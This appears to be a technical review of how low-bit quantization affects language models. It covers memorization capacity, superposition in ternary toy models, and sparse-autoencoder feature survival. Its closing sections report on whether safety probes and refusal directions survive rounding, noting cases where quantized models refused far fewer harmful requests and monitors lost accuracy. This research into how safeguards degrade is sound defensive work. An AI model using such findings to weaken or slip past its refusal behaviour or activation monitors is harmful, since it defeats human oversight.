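Rounding the trained models to 8 bits left this figure unchanged. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li's models lost more than half of their stored knowledge at 4 bits. Four bits are more than enough to hold two bits of facts, but rounding after training doesn't rearrange the weights to use that room.

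In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead used random data, which contains no patterns, so a model can only memorize it. They trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights on datasets of increasing size. The amount memorized rose until the model was full, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

Neither number applies to every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels and a different family of transformers, where the result was only 0.78 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge, takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

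These figures allow a rough estimate of how much larger a one-bit network has to be. If a full-precision network uses 3.6 bits per weight and a one-bit weight can hold at most one, the one-bit network needs 3.6 times as many weights. With the same number of layers, it has to be √3.6 ≈ 1.9 times as wide. Ternary weights hold up to 1.58 bits each, so a ternary network needs 2.3 times as many weights and 1.5 times the width. If the full-precision network uses only 2 bits per weight, a one-bit network needs twice as many weights and 1.4 times the width.

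The estimate rests on two doubtful assumptions. A model trained on ordinary text may not use all the capacity it has for memorizing random data, which would make the estimate too high. Even the best one-bit perceptron stores only 83% of a bit per weight, so one-bit weights in a language model may not store a full bit each, which would make the estimate too low.

Even so, the estimate agrees fairly well with the scaling results when only the weights are low-bit. At one bit, those results give 2.1 to 3.2 times as many weights, and the estimate is 2 to 3.6. For ternary weights, Maskey and colleagues' curve gives 2.5 and the estimate is 2.3. The measured increases in width also stay well below the factor of four that the counting argument in the previous section allows when weights go from 16 bits to one. The estimate doesn't cover low-bit activations, for which the results are much higher.

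The LessWrong commenter's guess of 10,000 times as many weights is about 3,000 times too high for one-bit weights with precise activations, but Am8ryllis's proposal also called for on-off neurons and for most of the weights to be zero. Frantar and colleagues found that setting 75% of the weights to zero hurts performance about as much as removing 38% of them, so the network needs 1.6 times as many. One-bit weights and activations require 15 to 50 times as many weights, and multiplying the two factors gives 24 to 80 times as many, or layers 5 to 9 times as wide. This is a rough estimate because multiplying the factors is least reliable at such low precision, and because Am8ryllis had recurrent networks in mind, whereas these experiments used transformers. The estimate is still more than 100 times smaller than the commenter's guess.

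### Facts stored in ternary models

Loss may understate how much a low-bit model fails to learn. Paudel and Sheshappanavar repeated the biography experiment, rounding the weights during training. Their models had 2.5 to 50 million weights and kept 16-bit activations. Each model was trained on more facts than it could store, and each person's facts appeared 1,000 times. The table gives each low-bit model's capacity as a share of the capacity of a 16-bit model with the same number of weights.

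| Weights | 2.5 million | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4 bits | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
| 3 bits | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Ternary | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |

At 25 million weights, the ternary model had 9% of the 16-bit model's capacity, but its perplexity (a measure of how many tokens a model is effectively choosing between) was only 1.6 times as high. Comparing only the models' losses would therefore miss most of the difference in capacity.

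Most of the decline with size came from unstable training. The larger ternary models gained capacity and then lost most of it, usually after the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, had fallen into a certain range. In the collapsed models that Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined token by token, the whole increase in loss came from the month of birth, which the ternary models had never learned to predict. These models began to give high probability to wrong months, while their predictions of the other facts hardly changed. The capacity formula adds up the loss over all the facts about a person, so very bad predictions of one fact can offset good predictions of the others. A measured capacity of 6% therefore doesn't mean that the model lost nearly everything it had learned.

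When the learning rate stayed high until the last 10% of training, the ternary models with 25 and 50 million weights retained about a quarter of the 16-bit capacity. This implies that they would need four times as many weights, or twice the width, to store the same facts. By comparison, Maskey and colleagues' larger models needed 2.5 times as many weights to reach the same loss. The best ternary runs at 25 million weights stored about 0.4 bits per weight out of a possible 1.58, so a better training method might store more.

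### Rounding after longer training

Kumar and colleagues also rounded finished 16-bit models, and found that the damage grew with the amount of text a model had trained on. They describe the added loss as

added loss ∝ (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−b/0.59)

The loss added by rounding rises by about 42% when the number of training tokens doubles, falls by about 21% when the number of weights doubles, and grows more than fivefold when one bit is removed. Once a model has been trained long enough, further training lowers its loss at full precision but raises its loss after rounding. The effect appeared with three rounding methods. In models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per weight, it becomes noticeable at about 5 bits and dominates below that. Such long training is common. For example, Kumar and colleagues give a figure of about 2,000 tokens per weight for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

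One likely reason is that longer training packs more information into the same weights, so each rounding error destroys more of it. Kumar and colleagues offer two other explanations, which they call speculative. Training may move the weights to a point where the loss rises more steeply in every direction, so the same small change does more damage. Networks may also build later features out of earlier ones, so an error in a basic feature would spread to every feature that depends on it.

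The learning rate may matter as well as the amount of text. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe two 2026 studies. One found that the error from post-training rounding rises sharply once the learning rate starts to fall, even while the full-precision loss is still improving. The other found that shortening the period when the learning rate falls, or raising its peak, makes models less sensitive to 4-bit rounding.

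Training with rounding in place avoids much of this damage, but it is less clear whether the remaining disadvantage grows with more training. Frantar and colleagues doubled the number of tokens for two kinds of compression and found that the same multipliers still fit. In the experiments in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), the disadvantage grew with more tokens and shrank with larger models. If it does grow with more training, multipliers measured at 20 or 100 tokens per weight would be too favorable for models trained on thousands per weight.

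### Equal loss and equal numbers of features

An effective parameter count is the size of the full-precision model that would reach the same loss. It doesn't measure how many features the model represents. The loss is an average over all tokens, and a rare feature affects very few of them. If losing one feature raises the loss by 5 on one token in a million, the average rises by only 0.000005. The gap of 0.03 in the 4-bit model described above could come from losing 6,000 such features, or from losing none and reading every feature slightly less accurately.

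Two models with equal loss can also use their neurons differently. A wider one-bit network could use the extra neurons to imitate finer weights. Three copies of a neuron, each connected to the next layer with a weight of −1 or +1, have a combined weight of −3, −1, 1 or 3, which is as many values as a two-bit weight has. The network would then represent the same features with the same overlaps, but with several copies of its neurons. Or it could spread its features over the extra neurons to reduce interference between features.

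If a one-bit network represents the same features in layers 1.8 times as wide, it has 44% fewer features per neuron. But the scaling results give only the width, not the number of features. Measurements of stored bits don't determine that number either, since the same amount of storage could describe a few precise feature directions or many crude ones.

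## Superposition in small networks trained with ternary weights

In a small network trained on artificial data, researchers choose the features and can examine each one, which they can't do in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. One informal experiment on LessWrong trained small networks with BitNet-style ternary weights. Superposition appeared much as it does at full precision, but in a network of five neurons, more of the features were arranged in opposite pairs than at full precision.

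### The ReLU toy model

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues passes F features through d neurons and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the feature direction wᵢ. The weights are tied, so the model uses the same directions to write the features into the neurons and to read them out. Each feature also has a bias in b, and a slightly negative bias cuts off small positive interference. A feature is zero on most inputs, but with probability p, the activation probability, it takes a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, in which more important features count more.

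The matrix WᵀW contains every overlap between two features. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions, which are close to 1 for features the network represents and close to 0 for those it drops. Without superposition, all the other entries are zero. For large networks, Elhage and colleagues use a single number, the dimensions per feature:

D* = d / (sum of all squared weights)

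The sum in the denominator is roughly the number of represented features. "Toy Models of Superposition" also calculates the share of a dimension that each feature gets, which is 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron, 2/5 in a pentagon and 3/8 in a square antiprism.

A single neuron is enough to show why opposite pairs are the first shape to appear as features become sparser. Suppose two equally important features, each active with probability p, have weights of 1 and −1. If only one is active, the ReLU removes the negative signal on the other's readout and the reconstruction is exact. If both are active, each readout is wrong by the strength of the weaker feature. The average loss is p²/3. Giving the neuron to one feature and reconstructing the other as its average value gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. The pair therefore has the lower loss whenever p is below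 4/7 (about 0.57), and at p = 0.03 its loss is about 33 times smaller than the alternative's.

The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that, for features that are only on or off, the best linear readout of an opposite pair explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains 97% when each feature is on with probability p = 0.03.

In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, D* stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity because the features formed opposite pairs. With five features in two neurons and p = 0.05, the best arrangement was a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature much rarer than the others, the pentagon changed to two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. The two arrangements therefore have similar loss, and a small change in the data can determine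 which one the network learns.

Correlated features, which tend to occur together, end up at right angles if there is room. With less room they point in similar directions, and with still less they merge into one direction. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions.

### The replication with BitNet layers

The LessWrong experiment repeated several of these tests with BitLinear, the rounded-weight layer used in BitNet. It also trained ordinary networks for comparison.

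With 20 features of decreasing importance in 5 neurons, the ordinary and BitNet networks looked broadly alike at most levels of sparsity but differed near an activation probability of 0.03. There, the ordinary network had many overlaps of varying strength, while the BitNet network represented a similar number of features with only opposite pairs and less total overlap. The BitNet network's biases also turned negative only at even lower activation probabilities. This probably reflects the same difference, since opposite pairs produce no positive interference for a negative bias to remove.

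The author describes this as less superposition that sets in later, but if the number of features is the same, the networks differ in how they arrange them. Ten directions of length one in five neurons have a total squared overlap of at least 10, and five opposite pairs reach that minimum. An ordinary network can end up above it because training doesn't minimize total overlap. Negative overlaps do little harm after a ReLU, and errors on important features count for more. *Emergent phases of superposition*, a 2026 study of the same toy model, also treats the number of represented features separately from their overlap.

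With 400 equally important features in 30 neurons, the BitNet curve for D* followed the ordinary one, including the flat stretch at 1/2, but was consistently lower over a small range of sparsity. A lower D* means fewer dimensions per feature and so more features per neuron. Taken at face value, this suggests more superposition, the opposite of what the smaller network showed. However, the difference may be an artifact of weight scale. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes this kind of measure arbitrarily. Making the weights 5% larger lowers D* by 9% without adding any features.

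The last tests used correlated features, first with 4 features in 2 neurons and then with two groups of 10 features in 10 neurons. The BitNet networks again reproduced the original findings, with correlated features at right angles and anticorrelated features in opposite directions. In the smaller network, the angles looked somewhat cleaner than at full precision.

The author calls the work too limited for strong conclusions. The post doesn't give the number of training runs or a measure of how much they varied, which matters because Elhage and colleagues found networks with two neurons so hard to train that they fitted each one several times and kept the best. The post also doesn't specify the rounding rule. The weights are more likely ternary than binary, because a binary matrix with one scale factor gives all its directions the same length and so can't drop a feature. It is also unclear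 whether the plots show the rounded weights or the high-precision copies kept during training. The author tested only one rounding scheme and didn't test intermediate bit-widths or few-bit activations.

BitNet b1.58's scaling scheme could affect the geometry of features because the average it uses as its scale factor includes the weights that round to zero. Suppose a network with five neurons represents ten features as opposite pairs, one pair along each neuron's axis, and drops ten others. Only 10 of the 100 weights are then nonzero, and each must be ten times as large in the high-precision copy as it is after rounding. Learning the scale factor separately would remove this obstacle to sparse weights.

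### Why coarse weights favor opposite pairs

A comment under the post gives two opposing intuitions. Heavy rounding might increase superposition because, like sparsity, it uses fewer bits to represent things. But coarse weights also leave fewer sufficiently different combinations of neurons, which should reduce superposition.

The sparsity that produces superposition in these networks is a property of the data, and rounding the weights doesn't change it. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyzes a simpler model in which the effect of sparsity can be calculated exactly. As Shi and colleagues summarize it, features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much rare large values dominate, is above 3. For a feature that is present with probability p and then takes a random value between −1 and 1, the kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing becomes worthwhile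 below p = 0.6, a threshold that doesn't depend on weight precision.

The intuition about fewer combinations holds for narrow layers. If the weights are ternary with one scale factor, every entry of WᵀW is a whole number times the square of that factor. To reconstruct a feature with w nonzero weights at its original strength, that square must be 1/w, so overlaps between features are multiples of 1/w. With 5 neurons, the smallest possible nonzero overlap is 0.2, which rules out the weak, varied overlaps of the ordinary network. With 30 neurons, it is about 0.03. This would explain why the clearest difference appeared in the smaller network.

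Two neurons show the effect at its strongest. The eight ternary directions (counted earlier) are:

- (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with length 1
- (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with length √2

Tied weights multiply a feature's strength by the squared length of its direction, so a feature on a diagonal is reconstructed twice as strongly as one on an axis. A single scale factor can't correct both. This problem doesn't arise with four features if they all lie on axes or all lie on diagonals, and either arrangement gives two opposite pairs at right angles. A fifth feature must either have a direction of a different length from the other four or share a direction with one of them.

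The table compares the options for five equally important features that are so rare that no two are active at once. The error is the average squared error when a given feature is active, summed over the five features, with the best scale and biases for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Features kept | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Regular pentagon, unrestricted weights | 5 | 0.08 |
| Two opposite pairs, fifth feature dropped | 4 | 0.33 |
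| Four diagonals and one axis, the best ternary arrangement of five | 5 | 0.32 |

At full precision, moving from pairs to a pentagon removes three-quarters of the error. With ternary weights, keeping the fifth feature barely helps, and the errors when features coincide could cancel the gain. A ternary network would therefore tend to stay with opposite pairs where a full-precision network switches to a pentagon.

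This matches the wider range of opposite pairs in the LessWrong experiment, but a layer of five neurons is less restricted than the calculation suggests. It has 40 ternary directions with two nonzero weights, all of the same length, and any two of them overlap by 0, 1/2 or 1 in magnitude. Giving each feature its own scale factor would also remove the unequal lengths, but the angles would still be widely spaced.

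### Cutting activations to signs after training

The BitNet experiment does not show how few-bit activations affect the same toy model. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) come closest to answering this in *The Signs Were Always There*. They trained the networks at full precision, then replaced each activation with its sign, keeping only the average magnitude for each input, and reconstructed the features with the network's own readout. The table gives the share of variance this reconstruction explained, weighted by importance and counting only the features the network represented.

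| Features | Neurons | Activation probability | Full activations | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.856 | 0.597 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.905 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.902 | 0.570 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.546 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.983 | 0.431 |

The signs preserved 63% to 70% of the explained variance with 5 neurons, but only 44% to 56% with 20. This may be because a typical input had about one active feature in the narrower networks, compared with four or five in the wider ones. The pattern is only suggestive because each setting used one random seed.

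Detecting whether a feature was present worked better than recovering its strength. Nalagatla and colleagues could detect 88% to 100% of the represented features from signs, including all 41 in one network of 20 neurons. Their standard was lenient: a feature counted as detected if a random input containing it scored higher than a random input without it more than 70% of the time. A later layer that has to read many features at once would need far fewer errors. The networks were also not trained with one-bit activations, so the results are weak evidence of what such training would produce.

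### Polysemantic neurons from noise

The first section described neurons that become polysemantic by accident, through random starting weights and a training penalty. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) shows that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty, so rounding error might too.

The main example is a version of the toy model with at least as many neurons as features and an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute activations. Training strengthens each of a feature's weights in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. The largest weight therefore grows and the others fall to zero, which leaves the feature on a single neuron. Two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/d, where d is the number of neurons. In half of these cases the two weights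 have opposite signs, so the ReLU removes the interference and both features stay on that neuron.

This predicts about F²/(4d) polysemantic neurons in a network with F features and d neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed with the formula. However, the data never contained two features at once, so features that shared a neuron could not interfere with each other. A critic predicted that the effect would shrink, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely do.

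L1 penalties can also reduce polysemanticity. In the toy networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), too weak a penalty left more polysemantic neurons, and too strong a penalty hurt performance. The two findings are compatible because a penalty reduces the number of neurons each feature uses but doesn't separate features that already share a neuron.

No one has tested whether rounding error has the same effect as noise, so what follows is inference. Rounding the weights is unlike adding noise to the neurons, because the rounding error is the same on every input until the weights change, so training can adapt to it. Rounding could still preserve accidental sharing. In the experiments with the L1 penalty, every weight ended up near −1, 0 or +1, so ternary rounding would barely change them.

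Rounding the activations is a closer match, since the error varies from input to input. It might also favor placing each feature on one neuron. The error on a single neuron is at most half a step, so a bias of minus half a step removes it. If a feature is spread evenly over 25 neurons, the errors add up to more than half a step in the positive direction on about 4% of inputs, and can reach 2.5 steps. Random starting weights could then put two features on the same neuron, as in the L1 case. At 8 bits, half a step is 0.4% of the largest activation, so any such effect should be much stronger at one or two bits.

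### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, no paper on arXiv appears to have trained the toy model with rounded weights or activations. The experiment would take little compute. It would vary the bit-widths of weights and activations separately, from one bit to eight, in networks of 2 to about 60 neurons, keeping the ratio of features to neurons constant. Each setting would need many random starts and at least two rounding rules, one of them with learned scale factors.

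For the smallest networks, a computer could also find the best ternary arrangement by trying them all. Five features in two neurons have only 1,287 combinations of the eight directions and the zero vector, and the computer would fit the scale and biases for each. If trained networks did worse than the best combination, the shortfall would come from the training method. If they matched it, any remaining disadvantage compared with full precision would come from restricting the weights to ternary values. For unrestricted weights, *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the loss that are tight when features are very sparse, but only for certain activation functions.

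The comparison would also have to control for weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every training step. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing the strength of weight decay changes the degree of superposition in toy models. In a BitNet layer, weight decay acts on the high-precision copy of the weights, and shrinking that whole copy by the same factor leaves the ternary pattern unchanged. The same weight decay setting can therefore affect the two kinds of network differently.

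A further version would have the neurons compute something instead of only storing features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found nearly two-valued weights in their network of 50 neurons. These weights resemble, but do not exactly match, the sparse binary codes that theorists had proposed for computing in superposition. It is still unknown whether deeper networks develop similar codes.

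## What rounding does to the features of trained language models

Researchers find features in a trained language model using either a sparse autoencoder or a probe, a simple classifier that detects one chosen property from the activations. In most experiments on precision, they round the trained model's weights and check whether the same tools still give the same results. At 6 bits, many autoencoder features have already changed substantially, but probes for broad properties, such as whether a request is harmful, usually still work at 4 bits. Because the rounding happens after training, these results measure damage to an existing arrangement of features, not the capacity of a low-bit network.

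### How rounding error reaches a feature

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Rounding moves every weight by up to half a step, so the neuron's value changes by the sum of these small errors, each multiplied by its input. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over the step size s, the total is typically about

0.29 × s × (length of the input vector)

where 0.29 is 1/√12, the standard deviation of a number spread evenly over an interval of length one. The readout for a feature then combines the errors of all the neurons, using a direction of length one. If the neurons' errors are independent and similar in size, the combined error has the same typical size as the error on one neuron. It is therefore about equal for every feature, however strong or weak the feature is.

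Rounding distorts weak features first because the same error is larger relative to their readings. An error of 0.2 makes little difference to a feature that reads 5 when active, but a feature that should read 0.3 might read anything from 0.1 to 0.5. An autoencoder also sets low readings to zero, so rounding can make a weak feature vanish on some inputs and appear wrongly on others.

Correlation gives a convenient measure of the damage. It is 1 when two sets of readings rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they are unrelated. If the error is r times as large as the feature's normal variation from token to token, the correlation between the readings before and after rounding is

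1/√(1 + r²)

Removing one bit roughly doubles the step size, and therefore r. If a feature has r = 0.1 at 8 bits, its correlation would be 0.995 at 8 bits, 0.98 at 7, 0.93 at 6, 0.78 at 5 and 0.53 at 4.

### Feature survival from 8 bits to 4

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured these correlations in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan rounded the weights to the nearest allowed value, with a separate scale factor for each neuron, and left the activations at full precision. For each model, Duan then applied a published autoencoder, trained on the original version, to the activations of the original and rounded versions on the same text (200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma).

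Duan classed a feature as "survived" if its readings in the two versions had a correlation above 0.9, "degraded" if the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9, and "damaged" if it was below 0.5. The table shows the results alongside the change in perplexity, where an increase means worse predictions.

| Bits | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: perplexity |
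|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +15% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +18% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% |

Gemma's average correlation fell from 0.97 at 8 bits to 0.94 at 7, 0.89 at 6, 0.76 at 5 and 0.49 at 4. Apart from starting somewhat low, these values are close to those the formula gives for r = 0.1, so the features behave much as if rounding added noise that doubles with each lost bit. At 6 bits, every Gemma feature that did not survive was still in the degraded range.

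At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved in all five random text samples that Duan tried, even though 18.7% of its features had degraded. Under a second procedure, which gave the model more context for each prediction, perplexity improved by 6.5% at 7 bits and by 3.5% at 6 bits, where barely half the features survived. Someone who chose a bit-width by perplexity alone could therefore pick one that changes many feature readings.

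The improvement may not be typical. Before any rounding, Gemma had a perplexity of 459 under the main procedure and 46 under the second. Pythia, a thirtieth of the size, had a perplexity of 68 under a procedure similar to the main one. The models tokenize text differently, so these numbers are not strictly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that something in the setup was hurting Gemma's performance. Rounding may have partly offset that problem, and a model running normally might not improve.

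### Which features survive

A feature's peak activation, its highest value anywhere in the text, was the best single predictor of survival. At 6 bits, 5% of the Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Pythia showed the same pattern, which the noise account predicts, with 13% and 96% surviving.

Duan also fitted a simple statistical model to predict which features survive rounding, using four measurements from the unrounded network, including peak activation and how often the feature was active. Its AUC was 0.97 for Gemma and 0.92 for Pythia. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen surviving feature scores higher than a randomly chosen feature that didn't survive, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers could therefore predict which features are at risk before rounding the network.

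Features that were active less often were no more fragile, and they survived slightly better once the analysis allowed for their strength. However, Duan counted only features active on more than one token in 1,000, which left out more than half of Gemma's dictionary and over 80% of Pythia's. The sample therefore excluded the features that a loss figure is least likely to reflect, such as one active on a token in a million.

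Mostly the same features failed under pruning, which sets weights to zero instead of rounding them. Duan removed the smallest weights, about 16% of them in Gemma and 17.5% in Pythia, to reach roughly the same perplexity as 6-bit rounding. The overlap between the two sets of failed features (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one) was 0.79 for Gemma and 0.86 for Pythia. If the two methods had damaged features independently, the overlap would have been about 0.37 for Gemma and 0.24 for Pythia.

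Pruning damaged 61% of Gemma's features and rounding damaged 49%, so the overlap of 0.79 is close to the maximum possible. Nearly every Gemma feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. Whether a feature fails seems to depend less on which weights change than on how much stronger its signal is than the disturbance.

### What the survival figures leave open

The percentages depend on the cutoff. At 6 bits, 80% of Pythia's features survive with a cutoff of 0.8, 62% with 0.9, and 44% with 0.95.

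Survival rates also depend heavily on the layer. The Pythia figures in the table come from layer 4. At layer 2, 99.95% of features survived rounding to 6 bits and 95% survived rounding to 5 bits. Rounding errors from more layers have accumulated by layer 4, which would explain the gap. However, each layer has its own autoencoder, and some dictionaries may be more sensitive to rounding than others. A single survival rate for a whole model would therefore mean little.

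Duan used the simplest form of rounding. Two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, choose the rounded values to reduce the error, and many 4-bit formats give each small block of weights its own scale factor. Features would probably survive better with these methods at the same bit-width, but Duan did not test them.

The main difficulty is that a fixed dictionary cannot distinguish a lost feature from one whose direction has shifted. If rounding turns a feature's direction by 30 degrees, the old readout still picks up 87% of the signal but may also pick up more interference from other features, so the correlation falls. A new readout along the shifted direction might recover the feature completely. Separating the two cases would require fitting new readouts to the rounded model and measuring how much of the signal they recover.

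Correlation can also overstate how well a feature survives rounding. If rounding halved all of a feature's readings, the correlation between the original and rounded readings would still be 1, but a detector with a fixed threshold would miss many of the feature's appearances.

### Sparse autoencoders on pruned models

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, but they tested only pruning and left quantization to future work. They removed half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B using Wanda, a method that tends to keep weights that are large and receive strong inputs. They compared autoencoders trained on the original models with new ones trained on the pruned models.

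At layer 12 of Gemma's residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer adds to, the original autoencoder explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, and the new one explained 88.3%. The gap was wider for the feed-forward layer's output, where they explained 63% and 75%. Gupte and colleagues also tested whether they could use the features to change one fact about a subject without affecting others. In the residual stream, the original autoencoder did worse than the new one on three kinds of fact about cities but better on three about Nobel laureates. Removing a quarter of the original autoencoder's weights did not change how much variance it explained in the residual stream.

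Duan's pruning test used the same Gemma model and layer and removed far fewer weights, yet only 39% of features survived. Wanda selects which weights to remove more carefully than simple pruning does, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also measured different things, which probably explains more of it.

Explained variance depends mostly on strong features. Suppose an activation vector contains one feature at strength 10 and ten features at strength 1, all at right angles to one another. The strong feature accounts for 100 of the 110 units of squared length, so an autoencoder that lost all ten weak features would still explain 91%. Duan's survival rate counts every active feature equally, so the same loss would reduce it to 9%. Gupte and colleagues also compared the original autoencoder with a new one, rather than comparing the original's feature activations before and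 after pruning. An autoencoder can reconstruct the pruned model's activations well even if many of its features now respond to somewhat different inputs.

### Probes on rounded models

Probes hold up much better than individual autoencoder features. In a second study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and to tell whether requests that look unsafe really are. Duan then rounded or fine-tuned the models and tested the unchanged probes on them. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and some used QLoRA, which does the same on a 4-bit model.

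| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or NF4 (4-bit) weights | −0.002 | 1.5% of cases | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ weights | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The three rows for rounding cover 840 combinations of model, monitor, layer, format and training run. A probe's AUC can stay almost the same when its scores become noisier, but this effect is too small to explain these results. The median probe for harmful requests had an AUC of about 0.946 before any change. If its scores were normally distributed and rounding reduced their correlation with the original scores to 0.9, the AUC would fall to about 0.90. A fall of only 0.006 implies a correlation of about 0.985.

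The probes may be less affected by rounding because they detect broad properties with strong signals, while an autoencoder's dictionary contains many weak features. NF4, a 4-bit format whose values are spaced to suit weights that follow a bell curve, should also cause less error than Duan's simple 4-bit rounding. Testing probes and autoencoder features on the same model, rounded to the same format, would show how much each explanation contributes, but nobody has yet done this.

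New probes trained on the changed models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases that Duan checked. The models still contained the information, but the old probes used an outdated direction. This evidence comes mainly from fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether the failed autoencoder features were lost or had shifted.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) includes a smaller test on prompts that resemble unsafe requests. NF4 rounding lowered the performance of unchanged probes by 3.6 points on the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 but by only 0.2 points on the 7-billion-weight version. Most of the drop in the smaller model came from one layer.

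### Steering vectors and refusal directions

Researchers can also steer a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations. They usually estimate the direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) estimated such directions separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The cosine similarity with the 16-bit direction was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits (an angle of up to about 9 degrees) and 0.945 to 0.990 in the 4-bit NF4 format (up to about 19 degrees).

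For the same effect on the tone of the text, steering reduced math accuracy at 8 bits and at 16 bits by amounts within 3 percentage points of each other. The result for NF4 was inconclusive. Bhandari and Wade estimated a new direction at each precision, so they did not test whether a direction from the 16-bit model works on a rounded model. Rounding alone did more harm in one model, Mistral, whose math score without steering fell from 54.5% to 36.5% with NF4.

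A high cosine similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how accurately the researchers estimated the directions. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reported a similarity of 0.996 for the refusal direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and helps control whether a model refuses. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that two estimates from different prompts would differ even if nobody had rounded the model. If each estimate uses half of the n prompts available per group, their expected similarity is about

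1/(1 + 4d/(nρ²))

Here d is the number of neurons and ρ is the distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the typical spread of one neuron's activation within a group. With Varshney's values of n = 89, d = 1,536 and ρ = 61, the formula gives 0.982. For the wider model that Chhabra and Khalili used, Varshney estimates that 512 prompts per group would give between 0.992 and 0.997. Chhabra and Khalili did not report the number of prompts, so their figure of 0.996 is not enough on its own to tell whether rounding moved the direction.

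Varshney then measured the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using the same prompts at each precision. At 8 bits the similarity was 0.9999, so any movement was too small to detect. At 4 bits it was 0.965, an angle of about 15 degrees. Estimates from different prompts within the 4-bit model had an average similarity of 0.980 (standard deviation 0.005), so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the movement.

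A model's behavior can change even when a feature's direction barely moves. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models with up to about 7 billion weights in several low-bit formats. The refusal direction's similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every rounded model in which Kadadekar measured it. Yet in nine combinations of model and format, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while general output quality held steady or improved. The largest fall was in the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 with 4-bit GPTQ weights. Neither the movement of the refusal direction nor three other internal measurements reliably identified the dangerous combinations.

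One possible reason is that the activations shift along the refusal direction while the direction itself stays the same. If every prompt scores lower on that direction, harmful prompts may no longer score high enough to trigger a refusal, even though they still score higher than harmless ones. Another possibility is that later layers respond differently to the same score. Kadadekar's measurements do not show which of these happened.

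Engineers may also round the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that 3-bit rounding caused 8.2 times as much error along the refusal direction in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B, because a few very large values in Qwen increased the step size for all the others. The same bit-width can therefore be much riskier for one model than for another.

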